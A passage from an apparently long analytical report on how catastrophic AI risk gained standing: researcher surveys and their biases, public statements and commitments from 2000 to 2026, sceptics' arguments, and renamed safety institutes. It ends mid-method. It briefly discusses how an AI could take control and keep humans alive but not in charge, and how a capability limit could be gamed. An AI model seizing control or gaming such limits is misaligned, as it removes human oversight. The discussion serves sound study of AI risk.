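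Another survey question is more useful here because it describes a problem in AI safety in the narrow sense. It summarises Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system that pursues a goal very effectively may sacrifice anything its designers forgot to mention. The question asks whether this argument points to an important problem.

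In 2016, 70% of respondents considered the problem at least moderately important, but only 39% called it very important or among the most important in the field. By 2023 that 39% had risen to 54%, and the share who put it among the most important problems had risen from 5% to 13%. Support therefore grew for work on a problem close to loss of control, as well as for safety in general. Respondents in 2023 still did not generally think that working on this problem was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

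The 2016 figures also suggest that the subject had some standing among researchers before the money arrived. Seven in ten agreed that Russell had identified a real and reasonably important problem, when the whole field was spending less than $7 million a year. But agreeing with an argument on a questionnaire is much easier than changing one's research topic, and three years later safety still made up only 0.3% of papers at the main conferences.

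### Whether the risk estimate really stood still

The median can stay at 5% even when many answers change, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for the probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Worry about the worst outcomes may therefore have fallen slightly during the year in which ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention.

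People leaving the 2022 survey early could also explain this fall. Of the 738 who took part, 559 answered the question about outcomes. If none of the others would have given the worst outcomes a 10% chance, the true share for 2022 would have been about 36%, slightly below the share for 2023.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey that a different team ran in late 2019. The team contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and got 524 replies (20%). The median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The difference from 5% may reflect small differences in how the survey worked, or a real dip between 2016 and 2022. With this result included, the estimated risk varies more than the three identical medians suggest, but it still shows no lasting rise.

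Researchers can also support safety work while doubting the public's fears. In 2023, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Of eleven worrying scenarios, false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Dangerous groups having engineered viruses or other powerful tools ranked third, at 73%.

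The 2023 respondents were also divided over the speed of development. About 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted by November 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures can't be used to establish a trend.

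### The people who did not answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected this bias. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently from those who did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar criticism to a much wider readership.

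Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey responded, so nonresponse could bias the results a great deal. Of those who responded, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That is nearly 1,600 people, or about 8% of everyone invited. If all the others thought the risk negligible, the median for the whole group would be close to zero. But nearly 1,600 published researchers are enough to refute the once-common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

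AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Human extinction first appeared on the third page of questions, and only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Almost everyone who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have left because of the extinction questions. Respondents received $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.

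AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. Their median for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey because they feel strongly about it, so an excess of worried volunteers can't explain the 5%.

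This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but a researcher who found such questions silly could still have recognised the organisers and declined. It also raises doubt about what the 5% means, since someone who has hardly thought about a question may choose 5% because it seems right for something unlikely but not impossible.

AI Impacts has some evidence on people who refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined, and only a dozen out of tens of thousands did. Two of them declined because they expected such surveys to encourage things they wanted to prevent, such as efforts to slow AI or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. A tiny informal poll suggested that people with such motives might make up 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts doubts the share is that high.

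The effect of these refusals can be estimated roughly by assuming that none of the refusers would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and that the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered. At a response rate of 15%, if refusers were a tenth of non-respondents, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would narrowly stay at 5%. If refusers were a fifth of non-respondents, the share would fall to about 48% and the median would drop below 5%.

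Other differences between respondents and non-respondents bias the results in both directions. Women answered at about two-thirds of the overall rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to answer, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so a more complete sample of them would raise the overall estimate.

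Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two of the main funders of AI safety, paid for the research. It is reasonable to be suspicious of this, because both have an interest in how seriously people take the subject. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please anyone because such work is easy to fund, and that much of the money went on payments meant to reduce non-response bias. Asking nearly identical questions each time is probably a better safeguard than the organisers' intentions, since it leaves less room to look for a convenient result.

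Bias also affects a change between surveys less than it affects a single result. If worried researchers were always somewhat more likely to answer, all the percentages would be too high, but the rise in support from 49% to 70% could still be real. The bias may not have stayed constant, because the response rate fell from about 21% to 15% and AI safety became much better known between 2016 and 2023. Even so, the rise in support is more reliable evidence than the 5% figure.

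### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, found that the way a question is asked can distort survey results much more than non-response does. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of the other participants.

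Two changes to the question could explain such a large effect. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. Anyone who thinks an event is far less likely than that has to write several zeros after the decimal point or round down to zero. With "1 in X", a million is as easy to write as a hundred. The examples also give people something to compare with. Someone who has just read that lightning kills 1 in 300,000 people may find 1 in 20 absurdly high for the end of humanity. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed.

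AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its results. Researchers who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would answer 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those answers can't all be clumsy attempts to express a tiny number. AI Impacts also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, although they had presumably seen other examples of rare events.

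These are fair points, and AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but none of this shows that they would resist the effect of the lightning example. Someone could test that by giving half the respondents in the next wave the other format. Until then, the 5% is best treated as a sign that researchers take the possibility seriously, and it is too unreliable to multiply by the world's population to estimate expected deaths.

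The 2023 survey contains smaller inconsistencies of its own. Respondents received one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

| Cause and period in the question | People who answered | Median | Share above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, with no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, with no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
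| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. In the question about overall outcomes, "extremely bad" should be at least as likely as extinction alone, but its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first question about extinction. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have led them to give less to the worst one.

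The dates are even more sensitive to wording. Respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

The question in these surveys covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who expects people to survive under the control of machines can give a high probability. AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%, and that "risk of extinction" can be misleading shorthand.

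Estimates of "catastrophe" may cover milder outcomes still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 international experts gave their judgements over several rounds. They thought that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the 5% for extinction, because the examples of catastrophe included financial losses of more than $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

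The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. By July 2026 people had used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The surveys are therefore better evidence of what researchers thought in a given year than of what would happen, but a history of legitimacy only requires evidence of what they thought.

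### Who counts as an expert

Estimates of the risk vary at least as much between groups of people as between formats.

| Group | Date | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same exercise | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 authors from leading AI venues | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
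| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Existential risk from AI | 25% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% |

The 59 people in the fourth row were connected with a summit on existential security. They know the arguments better than almost anyone, but many entered the field because they already thought the risk was high. Their estimate of 25% doesn't represent AI researchers in general, so a newspaper that reported "experts put the risk at 25%" would mislead its readers. Comparing conference authors from earlier years with safety specialists from recent ones would show a fivefold rise in concern, even if nobody had changed their mind.

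The Harvard audience was even more worried than the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to people having chosen to attend. It also points to the gap of more than two years between the surveys, changes in wording and broad answer bands.

Where researchers work may also affect their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the researchers at leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Company researchers may know more about what the newest systems can do, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress.

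A 2025 survey found that the respondents least familiar with ideas from AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Its author emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Learning the arguments for AI risk may make people more concerned, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and with roughly a hundred respondents, the subgroups are small.

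This result probably conflicts only slightly with AI Impacts' finding that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. In the AI Impacts data, people who had thought more about the risks also gave somewhat higher estimates, and a median in round numbers can easily fail to show such a difference.

In 2025 O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the largest of these surveys, asking more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Grace and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their own results that AI researchers widely share the concern about existential risk.

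The newer survey is larger, but its response rate was 4%, which implies about 100,000 invitations. Random error was already below 2 percentage points in the 2023 wave for questions that everyone answered, and the extra respondents reduce it only slightly. They do not address the possibility that the 96% who did not respond think differently. AI Impacts adds that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires and did not report trying to measure non-response bias. These criticisms come from the organisers of a rival survey, but the low response rate is still a serious weakness.

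The two conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. A researcher may give extinction a 5% chance when asked for a number, yet spend far more time worrying about disinformation or the power of large companies. That researcher would show a good deal of concern about extinction in a survey of probabilities but little in a survey of attitudes.

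## Public statements by scientists, companies and governments

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. By the end of 2023 one of the panel's two chairs had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 28 countries had declared that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Unlike confidential survey answers, these statements carry names, so they show which opinions a person or government could express in public without losing standing. They are weaker evidence of what the speakers believed, and most of them were not binding.

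### Coding a statement

A simple count would give a celebrity's signature the same weight as a law. Recording four things about each statement avoids this.

| What to record | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Outsider to AI; AI specialist; company; government or international body |
| Claim | 0: extreme outcomes are unlikely; 1: AI should be beneficial or safe; 2: AI could be catastrophic; 3: AI could cause human extinction |
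| Commitment | None; a request that others act; a promise by the speaker; a legal duty |
| Cost to the speaker | Reputation; time and money; a product or a lead over competitors; legal penalties |

Coders should work from the text that people signed, since the press release often makes stronger claims. The claim code records the strongest claim the text asserts, so a rhetorical question doesn't count. The cost code records what the speaker stood to lose at the time, even if they didn't lose it. Some of these decisions are hard, so two people should code each statement separately.

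### From Joy's essay to the Asilomar principles

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans "an endangered species", as Dixon reported in *Manifest Technology* (2000). He later suggested that scientists refuse to work on technologies that could do harm. His claim was as strong as any that followed, although it was only partly about AI. But he was one person and not an AI specialist, and some critics called him a neo-Luddite. The idea reached a large audience when it had almost no standing among researchers.

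In February 2009, a panel of AI specialists convened by the AAAI's president the year before met at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. They also noted that the biologists had faced sudden advances, while AI researchers found their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

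The panellists rated the danger low, and one of their three groups suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panellists still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed "too alarmist", and that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years.

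The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference at Asilomar. Most of the 23 principles are about making AI beneficial, safe and respectful of human values. The 21st calls for planning against risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to "their expected impact". A researcher who thinks the expected impact is close to zero can accept this principle without doing anything about the risks. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, agreed to the principles, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, though he was sceptical of existential risk.

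The number of signatories is also uncertain. The Institute's page gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, or 3,542 in all, but the counter at the top shows 5,720. The Institute probably stopped updating the text while people continued to sign.

### The statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) urged AI labs to stop, for "at least 6 months", training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It has 31,810 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which would have had to pause such training, did not sign.

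The letter's claim is hard to code. It asserts "profound risks to society and humanity" but raises the loss of control of civilisation only as a question, so it gets a 2. In support, it cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of existing language models. People with different worries could therefore sign it. The organisers warned in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that their explanations did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

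On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the award for AI research, but Martin Hellman won it for cryptography. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

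The full list of signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* labels just over half of the first 50 as AI scientists. Twenty of the 50 worked for companies that develop AI. The best-known names come first, so these proportions may not hold further down. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, is one of the AI scientists. His signature is more informative than most because readers can compare it with the panel's report from 14 years earlier, although that report gave the panel's opinion, which may not have been entirely his own.

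The heads of the three companies thus signed the statement that made the stronger claim but requested no specific action. They did not sign the milder one, which called on them to stop, perhaps because they thought a pause unworkable. Their signatures show that they were willing to call extinction a serious risk in public, but not what the companies would give up to reduce it.

Governments followed in November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The text does not mention extinction, and it treats control as one problem among many, including bias and privacy. The countries resolved to support a network of research on the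 safety of advanced AI and to meet again, but they qualified these and other intentions with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Although the commitments were weak, the United States and China both agreed to an official text that mentioned alignment with human intent, a phrase from a research field whose spending was less than $2 million in 2014.

### Promises and a proposed prohibition

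At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises about their own products. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a British government press release, lists 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung, China's Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Meta signed, although its leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Each company agreed to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. According to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations promised less than the companies, agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

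The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments risked losing a product, but they set their own thresholds, and nobody could fine them for breaking the promise. Outsiders could still check compliance, because the companies had promised something specific by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. This test is strict, since a company that missed one part counts as a failure. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined in February 2025, even as compliance fell short.

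On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Prince Harry, the former American military chief Mike Mullen and the Trump ally Steve Bannon.

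AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories when the superintelligence statement launched. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000 within weeks, and the Institute's counter showed 134,015 at some point after March 2026. That is about four times as many as signed the pause letter, but most of the signatories are not AI specialists. Signing was probably riskier for Peng Zhang, the head of Zhipu, and for the researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta who signed than for the celebrities who did.

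The statement makes the most drastic request in the series but one of the mildest claims. Its two conditions imply that superintelligence could be dangerous, but only the press release mentions extinction. The Institute's website dates the statement 22 September 2025 and the press release 27 March 2026, so a program that collects dates from web pages could put the event in the wrong year.

### Three proposals in autumn 2026

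In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked G7 leaders for an "international forum" on AI safeguards and argued that they should not leave safety to technology companies, as WOKV (2026) reported. Three more formal proposals followed in November.

Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) was published by the French president's office on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) carries the same text as a diplomatic statement. The opening describes the risks of the most advanced models as "inherently global" and too much for any one state or company to manage. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the call, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. They promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where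 appropriate". The French group CeSIA complained that the call was weak because it has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Far fewer governments signed the call than signed the Bletchley Declaration, but its promises are more practical.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot compel countries to act, but the deadline will make it easy to see if they fail.

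A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The sentence Altman signed in 2023 required nothing of OpenAI, whereas this proposal could constrain the company a great deal, but only if its competitors agree and the limits are hard to evade.

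The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay within the limit while its systems became more powerful, so its promise would do little to constrain it.

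### The codes compared

The code for the Paris Call comes from its opening paragraphs, and the one for Guterres from the request itself.

| Statement | Speakers | Claim | Commitment | Cost to the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's essay, 2000 | One technologist | 3 | Asks scientists to refuse dangerous work | Reputation |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | AI specialists | 0 | Suggests some research | Time |
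| Asilomar principles, 2017 | AI specialists and others | 2 | General principles | Almost none |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI specialists and the public | 2 | Asks labs to stop for six months | Little for most |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI specialists, company heads, public figures | 3 | None | Reputation |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 2 | Promise to cooperate and meet again | Time and some money |
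| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | 2 | Promise to withhold models that are too risky | Possibly a product |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Public figures, AI specialists, the public | 1 | Asks for a prohibition | Little for most, more for AI company staff |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies | At least 1 | Promise of alerts, testing and shutdown mechanisms | Time and money |
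| Guterres's request, November 2026 | Head of the UN | At least 1 | Asks states for a framework | Reputation if it fails |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Two company leaders | 2 | Promise that depends on other companies | Possibly a lead over competitors |

The two statements that mentioned extinction did not commit anyone to anything, while the Seoul companies, which promised to withhold products, referred only to severe or intolerable risks. This difference is to be expected, because lawyers read promises more closely than warnings, and 28 governments can agree only on words that all of them accept. These eleven statements are among the best known and are too few to prove a rule, but they are a good reason not to treat milder language as a sign of less worry.

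### Scientists who disagree

Prominent researchers have also called the danger remote. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun continued to reject the extinction warnings after Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, began to make them.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied to the extinction statement in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, calling extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario". They argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. In their view, AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its power, chips and data centres, and a superintelligent system would recognise this and try to keep people alive. It could do without them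 only if mining, shipping, chip-making and construction were all automated, which they say would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene.

The argument is strongest against a sudden takeover by a system that still needs human workers. It is weaker against a permanent loss of control, because a system that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge. It also relies on people using their chances to intervene, even if stopping meant giving up profits or falling behind a rival.

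Richards and colleagues also liken the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs all other considerations at any probability above zero. Karnofsky had made a similar objection in 2010. This objection is weaker against researchers who put the chance at 5%, as the median respondent did in the AI Impacts surveys, because a 5% chance of extinction would matter even if the loss were finite.

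The disagreement is narrower than the article's title suggests. Richards and colleagues accept that extinction by AI is possible and do not want research on it to stop, but they object to ranking it with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics because attention and money are limited. Their article scores 0 for the claim on the coding scheme, although they grant the subject some legitimacy as a field of study.

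Three of the four authors belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio works. The fourth is a vice president at Google, and several Google executives signed the extinction statement. Counting institutions would therefore hide the disagreement between people at the same institution.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two scholarly databases in September 2024, found 188 different publications and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers that were mainly about this risk. Many of these papers made bold claims with little support or assumed that a dangerous AI would have to be conscious. The criticism of these papers is fair, but as they note, most of the debate takes place in books, blogs and other works without peer review. Their search therefore missed many of the arguments that persuaded people in the field, and can't show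 whether those arguments are equally weak. Bareis and colleagues also concede that the support of respected scientists gives the warnings considerable legitimacy, which they consider a problem.

Nobody has compiled a list of sceptics comparable to the extinction statement's list of signatories. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute have staff who organise signatures, while researchers who think the subject unimportant have little reason to campaign about it. Counting signatures will therefore make scientific opinion look more united than it is, and anonymous surveys are a better guide to how opinion is divided.

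### When institutes drop the word "safety"

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain launched what the government described to Parliament as "the world's first AI Safety Institute". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with excessive regulation, and his department told the centre to look at "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

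The summit held in Paris in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the change of name as a significant shift from managing risk to promoting the use of AI.

When a government renames its AI safety institute, it could mean that the government no longer takes the subject seriously, or only that it wants to describe the same work in words its voters prefer. Comparing the institute's tasks, budget, staff and research before and after the change can show which. The British institute kept a substantial budget and started the Alignment Project under its new name. The change was one of emphasis, because the institute dropped subjects such as bias, which belong to AI safety only in the broad sense, and moved closer to AI safety in the narrow sense, even though it removed "safety" from its name.

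The American case looks more like a partial loss, because catastrophic AI risk lost some public endorsement in Washington but kept a place in an institution. Loss of control to a system that nobody has built yet is hard to count as a demonstrable risk, and an office with "innovation" in its name may find it awkward to recommend delay. But the government kept the office, which was still assigned to test models for some of the most dangerous abilities.

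A researcher who searched official documents for "AI safety institute" would see both countries' institutes disappear within five months and could easily conclude that the subject had collapsed. The French government dropped "safety" from the name of its summit but put the word back in the title of the Paris Call 21 months later.

### Signatures, laws and securities filings

Signing a statement takes a few minutes, and the signatory rarely has to do anything afterwards. It is also unclear which part of the statement each signatory agrees with. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories' identities by email or personal contact, while the Future of Life Institute lets anyone add a name to its letters and gives an address for people who believe theirs was added by mistake. The totals on the institute's website are also cumulative, so a rise from 65,000 to 134,015 shows that more people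 signed, but not whether the first signatories are still interested.

The organisers also use statements to change opinion. According to *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, they hoped that the extinction statement would bring the risk "further into the overton window" (the range of ideas that are respectable to discuss). The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted experts to know how many others shared that concern. Some people may therefore have signed because others had made it safe to do so. Their signatures are good evidence that the subject had become more respectable, but poor evidence of when the signatories began to worry. Company heads may also have had commercial motives, as critics have alleged.

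A speaker's later conduct is better evidence than a public statement. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, as Bareis and colleagues recount. A speech commits a government to little, whereas a law takes months of negotiation, makes enemies and can lead to penalties. In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety that would have made companies liable for certain catastrophic harms. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which requires companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Life Institute reported. Together, the veto and the signature show roughly how much regulation Newsom would accept because of catastrophic risk,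 and they show it more precisely than any open letter does.

Budgets are also informative, because a finance ministry that pays for an AI institute has less to spend on other things. But they can mislead if a government funds an institute mainly to attract AI companies.

Companies make their most careful statements to investors. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the important risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misstates or omits them. Lawyers and executives who are liable for a prospectus therefore review its warnings, unlike statements on a campaign's website. These disclosure rules have applied to Anthropic since it went public in November 2026.

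Filings have the opposite bias to advertising. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, even remote ones, because omitting a real one can be expensive. A mention of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that executives expect it. A filing is more revealing when the company describes a specific way its own models could cause great harm, adds such a passage from one year to the next, or warns shareholders that it may delay a profitable product for safety.

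## Dating the shifts

Donors and some scientists began to take catastrophic AI risk seriously between 2014 and 2016. Newspapers, governments and mainstream researchers followed around 2023, and funding rose to a much higher level in 2025 and 2026. The evidence is strongest for 2023, when several indicators that depend on different people changed within months of each other. Most of the series are too short for a formal test, so the other dates rely more on judgement.

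### Growth rates and ratios

A change point is the date when a series starts to grow at a clearly different rate. It is hard to see on an ordinary chart, where anything that grows by a constant percentage seems to take off suddenly. On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth is a straight line and a change in the growth rate is a bend, because growth of 40% adds the same amount to the logarithm whether the series starts the year at 10 or at 1,000.

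Donors apparently began increasing their grants for AI governance faster before ChatGPT appeared. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a chronology of 323 events in the field, shows these grants rising from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million the next year and $18.4 million the year after that. It describes an explosion after ChatGPT, and the larger increase in dollars did come in 2023. But the grants grew 2.9-fold in 2022 and only 1.8-fold in 2023, and ChatGPT was available for just the last month of 2022.

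Safety's share of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS is the best series for a worked example. The table's last column gives the range of ratios that chance alone could plausibly produce (a 95% interval).

| Year | Safety's share | Ratio to previous year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.33% | | |
| 2020 | 0.71% | 2.1 | 1.0–4.5 |
| 2021 | 0.66% | 0.9 | 0.6–1.6 |
| 2022 | 0.96% | 1.4 | 0.9–2.3 |
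| 2023 | 1.53% | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 |
| 2024 | 4.15% | 2.7 | 2.2–3.4 |
| 2025 | 6.07% | 1.5 | 1.3–1.7 |
| 2026 | 8.34% | 1.4 | 1.2–1.5 |

The ranges are wider when there are fewer papers. If two years have *m* and *n* safety papers, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/*m* + 1/*n*). The first ratio compares 9 papers with 26, so it is consistent with anything from no growth to a 4.5-fold increase. Four more papers in 2019 and four fewer in 2020 would have cut it from 2.1 to about 1.2, so it is weak evidence of growth. The ratio for 2024 compares 101 papers with 370, and even the bottom of its range is a doubling. These ranges account for chance but not for papers that the language model misclassified.

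### Fitting two lines

Cancer researchers have the same problem when they want to know whether the trend in a disease's rate has changed. *Joinpoint*, by Chen, Feuer and colleagues, describes the software that America's National Cancer Institute provides for this. The first four steps below follow their method, and the fifth is an extra check suited to a short series.

1. Take the logarithm of each yearly value.
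2. Fit one straight line and add up the squared errors.
3. Fit two lines that meet at a chosen year, try every permitted year, and keep the one with the smallest error.
4. Check whether the improvement is large enough to justify the extra line.
5. Remove one year at a time and repeat.

As an equation, the two joined lines are

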